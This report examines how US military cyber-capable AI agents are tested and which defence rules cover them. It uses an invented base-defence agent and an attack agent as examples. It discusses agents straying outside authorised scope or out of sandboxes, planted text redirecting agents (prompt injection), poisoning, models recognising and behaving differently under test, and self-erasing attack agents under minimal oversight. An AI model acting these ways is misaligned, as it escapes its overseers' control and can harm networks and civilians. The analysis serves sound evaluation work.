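# Testing and verification standards for cyber-capable AI in military and security use

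## Cyber-capable AI in armed forces, and the vocabulary of testing

A cyber-capable AI system is an AI model, with its tools and surrounding software, that can break into computer systems or defend them against intrusion. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text and code to produce more of the same, and it often comes from a commercial developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. On its own, the model only answers questions. To act on a network, it has to run as an agent, working in a loop with tools and memory to take a series of actions towards a goal. The software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory is called the harness.

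During 2026 the United States military deployed cyber-capable AI agents on its own networks and began planning others for use against foreign networks. In July, AI companies disclosed that agents had broken into the systems of outside organisations during testing. Before a commander lets an agent act on a live network, someone therefore has to find out what it will do there and provide evidence strong enough for others to rely on.

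### Military adoption in 2026

US Army Cyber Command runs and defends the Army's networks and attacks those of adversaries. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people who build AI agents and their harnesses and train the result, according to Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026). Every agent gets a work role from the human cyber force, such as host analyst or exploitation analyst, and a job qualification record like a soldier's. By August the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" searching the Defense Department's network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. By October the task force had "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents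 for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026). The agents first work in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep their actions from affecting anything outside it, and then move onto the Army's part of the network under human oversight.

*US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board inside the command decides how much an agent may do alone. In October a human still checked all the work. The pressure to change that comes from the agents' speed. Eubank claimed that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Lawrence reported that Eubank also told an Army conference that the command means to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time", and that none of its agents had strayed so far. The claim that none had strayed rests on the commander's word, since he offered no test data with it.

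Eubank's command has avoided the large commercial models, partly because of their cost. US Cyber Command, the joint headquarters for all the services, is instead working to adopt them. In May 2026 it formed a task force with the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence, to work out how models from OpenAI, Google and others can safely run on top-secret networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relays reporting by Politico, attributes the urgency to models that find security flaws faster than the best human hackers. Anthropic had released one of these, Claude Mythos, to a restricted set of users in April. Cyber Command does not want to depend on a single supplier either. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), its chief AI officer described infrastructure for swapping models regardless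 of vendor or country of origin, including an open-source Chinese model if operators want one.

### A network-defence agent, and the three things a tester can test

An agent might, for example, defend the network of an army base. It reads alerts from sensors, looks up any other information it needs, assesses whether an intruder has taken over a machine, and can isolate that machine (cut it off from the rest of the network). Its scope, meaning the targets, actions and times its commander has authorised, covers the base's laptops and office workstations at any hour. It must ask the duty operator before isolating a server, and it must log every action.

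Isolating a machine from the network is a standard defence against intruders. It stops an intruder from sending the machine commands or using it to reach neighbouring machines, although malicious software that can run without live contact with its owner may keep running. CISA's *Isolate Endpoints from Network* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, advises responders to establish what a machine does and who uses it before they isolate it, because isolating a critical machine can disrupt operations. The agent can therefore fail either by leaving an intruder connected or by cutting off a healthy machine that somebody needs.

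The example is invented, but the Army is buying a similar system. It has asked for an agent that tells genuine threats from false alarms, isolates machines or blocks traffic automatically, and opens a service ticket for each action, according to the call for proposals reproduced in IC News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*. Administrators must be able to adjust the confidence threshold for each level of response, stop pending actions within seconds through a "master kill switch", and undo what the agent has done, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*. ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* reports that in October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth a combined $2.6 million.

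*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates three levels that a tester could examine. The model interprets, reasons and chooses. The agent is the model plus its harness. The deployed system is one or more agents, together with the human operators and the organisation around them.

The model, the agent and the deployed system each need their own test. To test the model, a tester can give it an extract from a log and ask whether it shows signs of an intrusion. To test the agent, the tester gives it working tools and watches whether it isolates the right laptop and leaves the servers alone. To test the deployed system, the tester checks whether the duty operator on a night shift notices a wrong isolation and reverses it in time, or whether one agent cuts off a machine from which another is gathering evidence.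 Richard and colleagues point out that some behaviour appears only when the parts are combined, and that agents delegating work to one another shorten the time between a failure and its consequences. A good result for the model is therefore weak evidence of how the system will perform on the base. A bad result can also mislead, because a model that readily proposes isolating servers does less harm inside a harness that blocks the command.

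Cyber Command's plan to swap models shows why the distinction matters in practice. An old harness with a new model is a new agent, even if its name, screens and operators stay the same, and earlier test results describe its predecessor. The terms on which an agency gets a model also matter. As Defense One (2026) noted of the NSA, officials who speak of "access" may mean using a model through a service the company controls, running a copy inside a government environment, or receiving it for security testing. A government can freeze the version it tested if it holds its own copy, but if it relies on a company's service, it needs the company's promise not to change the model.

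### Four uses, and what a failure would cost

An AI model's mistakes do the least harm when it is used to find flaws in its operator's own software. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. If the model misses a flaw, the software is as exposed as before, though its owners may now feel safer than they should. If it reports a flaw that does not exist, an engineer wastes some time. Mistakes can do more harm when the agent is allowed to prove a flaw by exploiting it or to install the patch itself, since either can break a system in use.

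When an AI agent defending a network makes a mistake, it quickly damages its own side's systems. Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who heads the Defense Information Systems Agency, told an audience in November to imagine the second- and third-order effects of automating a configuration change on the networks they run. He still considers agents necessary because human defenders cannot keep pace with attackers who use AI (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization*). The Army already has a more limited alternative. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026) describes NimbusAI and GuardianGPT, assistants that let soldiers question a mass of sensor data in ordinary language. A person reads the answer and decides what to do, and so can catch a mistake before it affects the network, whereas the base's agent isolates a laptop without that check.

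Intelligence access means getting into a foreign network and collecting from it unnoticed. Officials told the New York Times, in the report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the NSA has used versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. About six Anthropic engineers have worked on site at the agency, although nobody has confirmed whether the model takes part in offensive missions, according to Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026), a summary of that newspaper's reporting. An agent that made detectable mistakes would expose the operation and the flaw it used to get in. One that strayed into a third country's network would commit an intrusion that no undo function could reverse.

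Failures are most damaging in the fourth use, causing effects on an adversary's systems. Army Cyber Command is seeking a tool for this under the code name ECHOTRIBBLE. Documents obtained by The Intercept and summarised in Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describe agents that move through a network, copy themselves onto other devices, disable or delete their target, and then erase themselves. Operators can set initial triggers for what and where to attack, but according to the project's page, the agent must "operate with minimal human oversight". Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant, asked whether such an agent might take down an American water utility on its way if the adversary had staged its attack from there. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* quotes him and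 puts the programme at an early prototype stage. Nobody outside the programme knows whether a working tool exists. Testing beforehand would be unusually important for this design, because an agent that reports home as little as possible and then deletes itself leaves its owners almost no record of how it behaves in use.

### Testing, evaluation and the words around them

Testing generates data on how a system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluation judges the data against stated criteria. Richard and colleagues separate both from the fielding decision, in which a responsible authority, usually outside the test organisation, weighs the evaluation alongside operational need, cost and schedule. Suppose testers stage 200 intrusions on a copy of the base's network and the agent isolates the right machine in 188 of them. That count is the test result. Evaluators then compare the 94 per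 cent success rate with a criterion of, say, 95 per cent and conclude that the agent falls short. The commander may still field it because an attack is under way and the alternative is to rely on two tired analysts.

Those 200 trials concern one test article, the exact version and configuration tested. Applying the results to the base requires an assurance case, which consists of claims about the system, evidence for them, and an argument that links the two. People tend to skip the argument. In this case it must include a reason to expect that a system that succeeded on a copy of the network, against intrusions staged by testers, will also succeed on the real network against real attackers.

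Verification and validation test different things. The *verification* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term as confirmation, through objective evidence, "that specified requirements have been fulfilled". NIST's *attribute validation* entry concerns the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". In SEBoK, the shared reference work of systems engineering, *Verification (glossary)* describes a verified system as one that engineers built right. *Validation (glossary)* describes validation as giving confidence that they built the right system for the setting it will work in. Suppose the specification requires the agent to isolate a machine within ten seconds of concluding that an intruder controls it. Testers can verify this with a stopwatch. If the base then finds that the agent keeps cutting off the laptops of logistics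 staff because their odd working hours look suspicious, the agent has failed validation even though it meets its specification.

Certification has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* defines it as a comprehensive assessment of an information system's security controls, done to support accreditation, the official decision to let the system operate. For the agent, a certifier would check that only authorised staff can change its permissions and that nobody can alter its logs, but the agent can have all its security controls in order and still isolate the wrong machines.

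A red team is a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation's defences, according to IADC Lexicon's *Red Team*, which adapts the definition from a US government glossary. Army Cyber Command has an "agentic red team", meaning AI agents that play the attacker against networks. The term also has a second use, in which red-teaming an AI system means attacking or provoking the system itself to make it fail, for instance by trying to make the base's agent isolate a healthy server. *AI Red Teaming*, which Spring and Bawa wrote for CISA, classes this as one part of test, evaluation, verification and validation, to be done by a third party.

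### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

A conventional defence program might block any address after five failed logins. A tester tries four, five and six failed logins, and if the program behaves correctly in each case, there is good reason to trust it at fifty. Testers do not need to try every input because the written rule divides all possible inputs into groups in which one case can represent the rest.

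Nobody has written such a rule for the base's agent. Its instruction amounts to "isolate machines that an intruder controls", and the criteria for recognising control are inside the model, in a form its developers cannot read. The tester can still run cases, but has no principled way to say which other cases each one represents.

The agent's behaviour also varies from run to run. Given the same alerts twice, it may query different records and reach different conclusions. For a single answer, testers can handle this by repeating the question and counting how often each answer comes up. But when an agent works through a series of steps, as Richard and colleagues explain, each output becomes the next input, so small differences can grow. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete ten steps correctly only about 60 per cent of the time, assuming its errors are independent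 and it never recovers from one. Real agents sometimes correct their mistakes and sometimes build on them, so testers have to run whole tasks to find the true figure.

The agent also chooses its own steps, such as which logs to read and which tools to call, so it partly determines its own inputs, which a tester of ordinary software would control. If it keeps a memory, it also drifts from the tested version without anyone installing an update. Army Cyber Command's routine adds to the problem. Eubank told AFCEA's conference that when an agent makes a mistake, people teach it the right way and it "retrains itself". Each correction therefore produces a system that nobody has yet tested in full.

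The comparison with soldiers is also weak because a job qualification samples a few tasks and relies on the candidate's general sense for everything else. William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at RAND, told The Intercept that people trust 19-year-old Marine corporals with live rounds because the corporals know enough about the world to recognise what they should not do, and that current public AI lacks that knowledge. If he is right, an agent can pass the same qualification as a human analyst and still give much weaker grounds for trust.

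Spring and Bawa reject the idea that AI needs a drastically different approach. They argue that ordinary software has always been unpredictable, and cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software could carry out operations in the wrong order. That fault was hard to reproduce and led to several deaths. They also cite Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no general method can prove in advance how an arbitrary program will behave. This is a good case for keeping the discipline of software testing, with its stated criteria, repeated trials and outside testers. It gives less support to the particular inference that agents weaken, because the Therac-25's engineers knew what dose the machine should deliver, and its program did not pick new tools or rewrite its memory between patients.

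### What a test regime has to establish

Testing tool access means checking whether an agent uses its tools only within its authority. The base's agent has a command that could isolate any machine on the network, and testers need to know whether it uses the command only within its scope, including when a server looks infected and the duty operator does not answer. Sandbox integrity means that nothing gets out of the copied network into a live one. Testers have to be sure of this because they will let the agent face real attack tools, perhaps used by another agent.

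Provenance is the documented origin and handling of the model's training data and of its weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model does. Someone who tampered with either could make the agent ignore a particular intruder. Manipulation happens later, while the agent is in use, when an adversary who knows that it reads the logs plants text there to mislead it. DefenseScoop reported that Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, told a conference audience, "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed." In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Sutton (2026) called for priority on securing models and the "AI stack" beneath them.

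Two further questions underlie all of these. The first is whether a test measures what its users think it measures, since an agent that catches 188 of 200 staged intrusions may have learned to recognise signs of staging. The second is whether the test's results hold in the field. According to Richard and colleagues, evidence comes from a particular test article, under particular conditions, at particular sampled points, and by particular measures. It supports a claim about the agent on the base only to the extent that each of these matches the agent's actual use there.

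## Military test rules and what they leave out

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, has binding rules for testing cyber weapons, its systems' ability to withstand cyberattacks, and AI. None of the three has a provision written for AI agents. The rule for cyber weapons covers an agent that attacks foreign networks but not one that defends an army base. The rule for AI does not cover the kind of model that both agents run on.

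### Rules, guidebooks and benchmarks

The department issues its binding rules as directives, instructions and manuals. A senior official signs them, and they apply to every service and defence agency. Anyone who wants to skip a required test needs permission from an official authorised to give it.

The Department of Defense (2025) gives non-binding advice in its guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems during development. It recommends involving testers from the start, because developers keep refining a model and somebody has to evaluate each refinement. It warns that configurations change so fast that testers and executives struggle to generalise from any one test. It also recommends supplementing testing with formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software has a given property. On the army base, such a proof could cover the part of the harness that stops the agent from isolating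 a server without permission, because that part is ordinary code, but not the model's judgement that an intruder controls a laptop.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare systems or versions. The 200 staged intrusions on the copy of the base's network would become a benchmark if the Army ran every later agent against them. The score would have no consequence until a rule or contract set a pass mark.

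The department's binding instruction on cyber weapons lists the qualities that testers must consider, but the standards and metrics for each are in an August 2024 guidebook that only authorised users can read. The public can therefore see that testers must consider an attack tool's reliability, but not how reliable it has to be.

### Instruction 3600.03: testing cyber weapons

The closest thing to a public US standard for offensive agents is the Department of War's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (Instruction 3600.03, 2026), which took effect on 15 July 2026 and replaced a version from January 2022. It covers tools for attacking an adversary's systems, the platforms that deliver them, and tools for getting into a network to prepare an attack. It also covers any code whose decision logic causes an attack effect, including logic based on AI. That wording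 is broad enough to include AI agents, although the instruction never mentions them.

The instruction covers tools that the armed forces develop under their military authorities. It does not cover intelligence work, so the NSA can test its signals intelligence tools in its own way. The NSA's reported experiments with Mythos on foreign networks would probably be exempt for that reason, but an Army attack tool that used the same model would not be.

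Suppose the Army builds an agent to enter an adversary's military network and disable the servers that schedule fuel deliveries to its tanks. Before settling the test plan, testers must formally assess the hazards. They look for ways the agent could interact with critical infrastructure, or with systems where a failure would be catastrophic, such as nuclear command and control. Their findings determine the strict limits placed on the test. For example, they might discover that the test network has a maintenance link to a real power supply, and cut the link before the agent runs.

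Next they go through a standard table of 23 considerations, one of which, combat assessment, divides into three. They can adapt the table to the type of tool, the mission, its urgency and the hazards they found, but they must approve the adapted version before testing starts and give a detailed reason for anything they leave out. Some of the considerations transfer easily to the fuel agent:

| Consideration | Meaning | What testers could check for the fuel agent |
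|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Whether the tool or its data could reveal who is behind it | Whether traffic to a commercial model service gives away the operator |
| Detectability | Whether somebody could notice the tool | Whether defenders spot the agent while it explores the network |
| Collateral damage assessment | Unintended harm to systems, people or organisations other than the target | Whether the agent also disables a civilian supplier's servers |
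| Co-optability | Whether somebody could take over or reuse the tool, and with how much effort | Whether text planted on a server could redirect the agent |
| Command and control | Whether commanders can direct the tool | Whether an order to stop reaches every copy |
| Configuration management | Control over versions and settings | Whether the agent in use is the one that testers examined |

Developmental and operational testing come next, done together where practical. Developmental testing finds faults while engineers are still building the tool, and operational testing checks whether it works for real users in realistic conditions. The services should use the National Cyber Range Complex "whenever reasonable". The complex is a set of closed test networks that they can use for free.

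Evaluators then judge independently whether the tool meets its technical requirements, and document the conditions in which it would fail. They must keep evaluating it once it is in use, with data from real operations. The military services store the plans and results where other testers can use them. If the tool or its target environment changes, developers must inform their service's lead office for cyber capabilities, which decides whether to retest it.

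In an emergency, a combatant commander, who leads the forces in one region or function, may waive some of the test considerations but never all of them. For operations under Cyber Command's authority, the head of that command decides whether to grant the waiver. The service must still complete the waived tests and report any unintended consequences, but the instruction sets no deadline for those tests, and the request form lets a commander ask for a waiver of unlimited length.

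### How well the framework fits an agent

The framework suits a tool with a fixed function, such as an exploit for one model of router, because testers can list the software versions on which it works and those on which it fails. The instruction's stated aim is to give commanders measurable confidence that a tool "performs as designed". The fuel agent's design specifies its tools, instructions and limits, but the agent chooses its own route through the network and many of the machines it touches on the way. Testers cannot list in advance all the conditions in which it would choose badly.

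They can still use the table. A service may also add a consideration for staying within scope, since the instruction allows it to modify the framework and recommend permanent additions, but it is not required to. If testers measure performance by whether the fuel servers went down, an agent that reached them through a forbidden network could score well unless someone had recorded its route.

The instruction's exclusions are a bigger problem. One of them covers tactics, techniques and procedures, including the use of functions already present on the target. This makes sense for a conventional tool, because a human operator chooses the technique, and training and supervision govern the choice. But the fuel agent chooses its own technique, and it might shut the servers down with the administrators' own command, without damaging anything. On a strict reading, the test excludes that choice, even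 though it is the behaviour the commander most needs evidence about. The clause on AI-based decision logic gives testers a basis for including it, but the instruction does not resolve the conflict.

Another exclusion covers unmodified, publicly available software. A service could argue that an open-source model downloaded from the internet needs no testing, even if the harness around it does. This would matter little if the service tested the whole agent anyway, but testing only the harness would miss the model, which makes the agent's decisions.

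Retesting also depends on people knowing that something has changed. A developer who installs a new version can report it, but Army Cyber Command's agents retrain themselves, according to the commander, and so can change without a new release. The instruction leaves the triggers for retesting to each service's lead office, so each service would have to decide how many corrections make an agent count as a new tool.

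### Manual 5000.103: testing resistance to attack

An agent can also be attacked. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), or Manual 5000.103, which took effect on 25 February 2026, requires tests of how well a system prevents, detects, contains and recovers from a cyberattack. It applies to all the department's systems, from early prototypes to equipment already in service, so it covers both the base's agent and the fuel agent. It also covers commercial services, so the tests are still required when the department buys access to a company's model.

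A working group first maps the system's attack surface, the points where an attacker could reach it. The group then runs a war game in which designers, operators and people playing attackers and defenders work out how an attack would affect the mission. It uses the results to decide what to test first. A qualified team independent of the developers then attacks the system, the developers fix the faults, and the team tests again. Testers may not drop a component from testing because they know it will fail, and some testing must take place before every decision to authorise the system to operate.

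A readiness review also checks the rules of engagement, which include lists of what the attacking team may and may not strike. These lists protect bystanders from the testers. When the attacker is an AI, like Army Cyber Command's agentic red team, the lists define what the agent may attack, and someone has to test whether it will follow them, but the manual includes no such test.

AI has one entry in the manual's table of attack surfaces. Testers should "consider" poisoning of the training data and the model's parameters, altered analytics, and extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model from its answers. That wording is weaker than the table's instruction on supply chains, which is to "evaluate" the software's origin. The AI entry does not name prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the model treats as an instruction, although the phrase "other attacks" could include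 it.

The manual is more exact than the instruction on cyber weapons in how it deals with change. It requires a new risk assessment for each new software release, component or attack technique, and for each change in a vendor's supply chain. If Cyber Command replaces the model inside an agent, its testers must therefore reassess the agent's security. The manual also calls for contracts that let the government into a contractor's test laboratories and facilities. A company that sells access to a model running on its own computers may be reluctant to agree.

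The rules call for evaluating the ability to report an attack to a "responsible entity, which may be a non-person entity", and to enable that entity to respond. This wording leaves room for an AI agent to act as a defender. Such tests would expose an agent that responded too slowly to save a base's network, but because they center on attacks, they would be less likely to expose one that disconnected healthy laptops when no attack was under way.

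Tests on a closed range do not require an authorisation to operate or a certified red team. This exemption is reasonable for ordinary software. For the fuel agent, it rests on the assumption that a system built to break into networks will not get out of the range.

### Manual 5000.101: operational testing of AI

Operational testing checks whether an agent isolates the right machine in real use. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), or Manual 5000.101, sets out how to do this testing for AI. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with the right answers attached, such as photographs labeled "tank" or "truck". Under paragraph 1.1.b, it "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". Large language models are generative AI, and developers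 commonly use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make them better agents. The manual therefore does not cover the base's agent or the fuel agent.

According to the same paragraph, the manual will be updated once test procedures for these kinds of AI mature. No revision appears to have come out by October 2026. The July instruction on cyber weapons covers AI-based tools but does not list the manual among its references.

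Both agents must still undergo some operational testing under the department's general rules, but testers have no binding method for this kind of AI. Much of the manual would suit this work if testers chose to use it. It calls for testing the model together with the rest of the system and its human operators, and for checking whether users recognise unexpected behaviour in time to react. Test plans must also state whether a model trains during the test, and those who run the system must be able to return it to an earlier version.

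The manual's measures of accuracy need more adjustment. Recall is the share of real cases that a model catches. On the base, the agent isolated the right machine in 188 of 200 intrusions, a recall of 94 per cent. Precision is the share of the model's positive calls that are correct. If the agent also cut off 47 healthy machines during the trial, only 188 of its 235 isolations were correct, a precision of 80 per cent. Neither figure shows whether the agent asked the duty operator before isolating a server, and isolating a compromised server without asking raises both. The manual also calls for a count of how often a system performs unintended tasks, which would include isolating a server without asking if testers had defined acting without permission as unintended.

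The manual requires tests of a system's survivability to include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Data poisoning means tampering with training or test data, interrogation means questioning the system to obtain information, and evasion means deceiving it so that it fails at its task. The glossary defines extraction as using AI to retrieve information from data, which is not an attack, so a tester who followed that definition would not try to steal the model. The list also omits prompt injection, although testers could treat it as a form of evasion.

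A separate instruction on AI that writes software for the department took effect on 8 September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, have a person approve AI changes to functions critical to security or safety, and record which models and versions they used. These rules clearly apply when engineers use AI to build a harness. They are harder to apply if the fuel agent writes a short program during an operation, runs it once and discards it, because the review takes place before code joins a project's codebase and this program would never join one.

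### Directive 3000.09: autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Apart from lethality, an agent that decides by itself which servers to disable fits that description. However, the Department of Defense excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" from the directive.

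The revised text of January 2023 included the exclusion, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported, and the Congressional Research Service repeated it in March 2026. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The deadline was 3 September, but no new text appears to have become public, so it is unclear whether cyber agents will remain excluded.

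There is a practical case for leaving cyber weapons out of the directive. A cyber weapon often depends on a flaw that the adversary could repair next week, and a review process designed for missiles might take longer. The case is weaker for an AI agent, because it can look for another flaw if the first is repaired, and because it selects targets, which is what the directive exists to control.

Proposals for the update differ in how much they would change. CSIS would treat a kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tighter definitions within the existing directive and warns that people already confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "agentic warfare". Either approach could cover cyber agents only if the department also removed or narrowed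 the exclusion.

### What a legal review needs to know

The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires its parties, under Article 36, to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

The reviewer of a cyber weapon first needs to know what it does to its target. Code that destroys a turbine clearly causes the kind of damage that the law on attacks regulates. Lawyers disagree about code that only stops a computer from working. Testers can show whether the computer recovers after a restart, needs new software or needs replacing, and what happens to the equipment that depends on it.

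The reviewer also has to know whether the weapon can be aimed at a military target and whether its effects stay within limits afterwards. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, spread to computers in many countries but sabotaged equipment only where it was set up like that of Iran's uranium enrichment plant. NotPetya, in 2017, entered through Ukrainian accounting software and destroyed data at companies around the world. A test on one target computer would have missed this difference. Testers need a network that includes computers that are not targets, and enough time to see where the weapon spreads.

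With ordinary malicious code, an engineer can often show the reviewer the condition that triggers the damage. With the fuel agent, the trigger may be that the model classifies a server as belonging to the adversary's army, so the evidence has to come from repeated trials. Those trials must include plausible wrong targets, such as a civilian airline's fuel system. The reviewer's conclusion then holds only for the tested version of the agent, under the same limits.

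A lawful weapon can still be used unlawfully, so the commander must also judge each attack, including whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The collateral damage assessment in the Department of War's instruction on cyber weapons could supply much of the evidence for both the weapon's legal review and the commander's decision. But the instruction mentions legal review only in its waiver request form, and it doesn't require testers to ask the lawyers what information they need.

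### British and NATO rules

The British Ministry of Defence published Part 1 of JSP 936, its rules on dependable AI, in November 2024. In British publications of this type, Part 1 contains binding directions and Part 2 contains guidance. JSP 936 applies the ministry's ethical principles, including reliability, to AI throughout its life, and it covers AI in general rather than focusing on supervised learning. A British version of the base's agent would therefore have to meet a binding AI rule, while the American one does not. The American instruction gives testers of an attack tool more guidance, because JSP 936 has no comparable table of considerations for cyber weapons.

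In 2021, NATO allies adopted principles of responsible use that call for AI to have well-defined uses and to be tested for safety, security and robustness within those uses. The principles leave the test methods to the certification procedures of NATO and its members. "Defend the base's network" might count as a well-defined use, but a tester would learn little from it about which of an AI agent's possible actions to try.

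### Two agents under the American rules

| Rule | Agent defending the base | Agent attacking the fuel network |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction 3600.03, cyber weapons | Outside: it does not attack or exploit an adversary's systems | Covered, if it operates under military authorities |
| Manual 5000.103, resistance to attack | Covered | Covered |
| Manual 5000.101, operational testing of AI | Outside: its model is generative | Outside: its model is generative |
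| Directive 3000.09, autonomous weapons | Outside | Outside, unless the update changes this |
| Legal review of weapons | Not normally needed | Needed |

Manual 5000.103 covers an intruder who tries to alter the logs of the agent on the base, and a competent test team should find that weakness. Only general operational testing and the contract terms guard against the agent cutting off logistics staff because they work odd hours, or isolating a server while the duty operator is away. The Army asked for a kill switch and an undo function in Project Griffin, and testers can check both, but another buyer could omit them without breaking any rule in the table.

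The fuel agent faces more tests, but these have limits. In Hyrum Anderson's example, an attack agent takes down an American water utility on the way to its target. The hazard assessment should identify the danger to utilities, but its purpose is to set boundaries for the test. During a real operation, a utility's protection depends on whether the testers' collateral damage assessment included utilities in the agent's path and whether the commander acted on the result. Evaluators are then supposed to keep judging the agent from operational data, but they would have very little if the agent erased itself, as the ECHOTRIBBLE agents are meant to.

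## What a test result proves about a fielded system

Requiring a test doesn't guarantee that its result will hold on a live network. In tests on a copy of the base's network, the agent isolated the right machine in 188 of 200 staged intrusions. To rely on that figure, the commander has to assume that the agent on the base is the one that was tested, that the base's network resembles the copy, that the 200 intrusions represent future ones, and that the agent doesn't act differently because it is being tested.

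### From the copied network to the real one

Engineers can check that the fielded agent matches the tested one by recording a digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights, the harness's code and the list of tools, then comparing it with the fielded agent's fingerprint before the agent goes live. The fingerprint doesn't cover anything the agent has remembered since the test. Richard and colleagues give a naval example, in which an agent keeps a picture of nearby ships and passes both sightings and its own inferences to the next watch without distinguishing them. On the base, the agent might note on Monday that a laptop seems suspicious and treat the note as fact on Thursday.

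Testers could wipe the agent's memory every night, but it would lose what it had learned about the network. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the certified agent, feeding it a sample of live inputs, and comparing its decisions with those of the agent in service. If the decisions increasingly differed, testers would know that their results no longer described the agent in service, but not which agent's decisions were right.

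Testers can match test conditions to real use by copying the base's software, traffic and staffing, and recording where the copy differs. But the agent chooses which logs to read, so two runs that start from the same alert can end with different evidence. Testers then may not know whether a bad result came from the condition they varied or from which logs the agent read.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that a clean test result limits the failure rate on the kind of input tested, but sets no limit on failures in the field without a reason to think the inputs there are similar. To measure how far test conditions can be from real use, Kaur, who works for the research arm of the security company APIsec, compared two common sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another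 as to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how well the prompts resemble real attacks, but the argument about clean results applies to any test.

The sample of intrusions also has to represent the whole range. Testers usually sort cases into classes and try a few from each. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that proposes two transfers of military units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before it starts. A tester who sorted by type of action would put both in the same class. The base's agent could make a similar mistake with workstations. Isolating a clerk's workstation is a nuisance, but isolating the duty operator's may cut off the person who approves isolations and reverses mistakes. Both are within the agent's scope, and a tester who picked a few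 workstations at random would probably miss the duty operator's. Sorting cases by consequence helps, but only with consequences that someone has thought of beforehand.

Ordinary software rarely behaves differently under test unless someone designed it to cheat, as some carmakers did with software that recognised emissions tests. AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, so evaluators need separate evidence that an agent will behave the same way in the field. An attacker can also change a system's behaviour after testing. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that testing which ends at certification cannot rule out an attacker who interferes only afterwards, because until then the system behaves exactly like a sound one.

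### Why the argument is the weak link

Richard and colleagues extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and examined what each practice assumes about the system under test. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists. They found eight assumptions in four clusters and argue that agents weaken all eight. For three of the clusters, they worked out ten narrower claims that testers might still be able to support.

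| Cluster | What established testing assumes | Narrower claims |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability: testers can describe the system in advance | Behaviour falls into classes that a few cases can represent; testers can specify the inputs; the set of connected tools and services stays fixed | The agent is trustworthy in one limited role; testers can recognise an unsafe plan even if the final answer looks right; rules check serious actions before the agent carries them out |
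| Stability: the description stays true | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process; evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change; the objective stays fixed | Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from random variation; they can find its cause and judge whether it was justified; corrections reach everything that depends on them in time |
| Composability: results for the parts hold for the whole | A part behaves in the assembled system as it did alone | Testers have re-established confidence in the whole assembly; they can observe what agents pass to one another; they can trace failures to their origin; they can detect new behaviour that arises from the combination |
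| Supervisability: a person can control the system | An operator understands the system and has the authority and time to stop it | None yet: this needs experiments with human operators |

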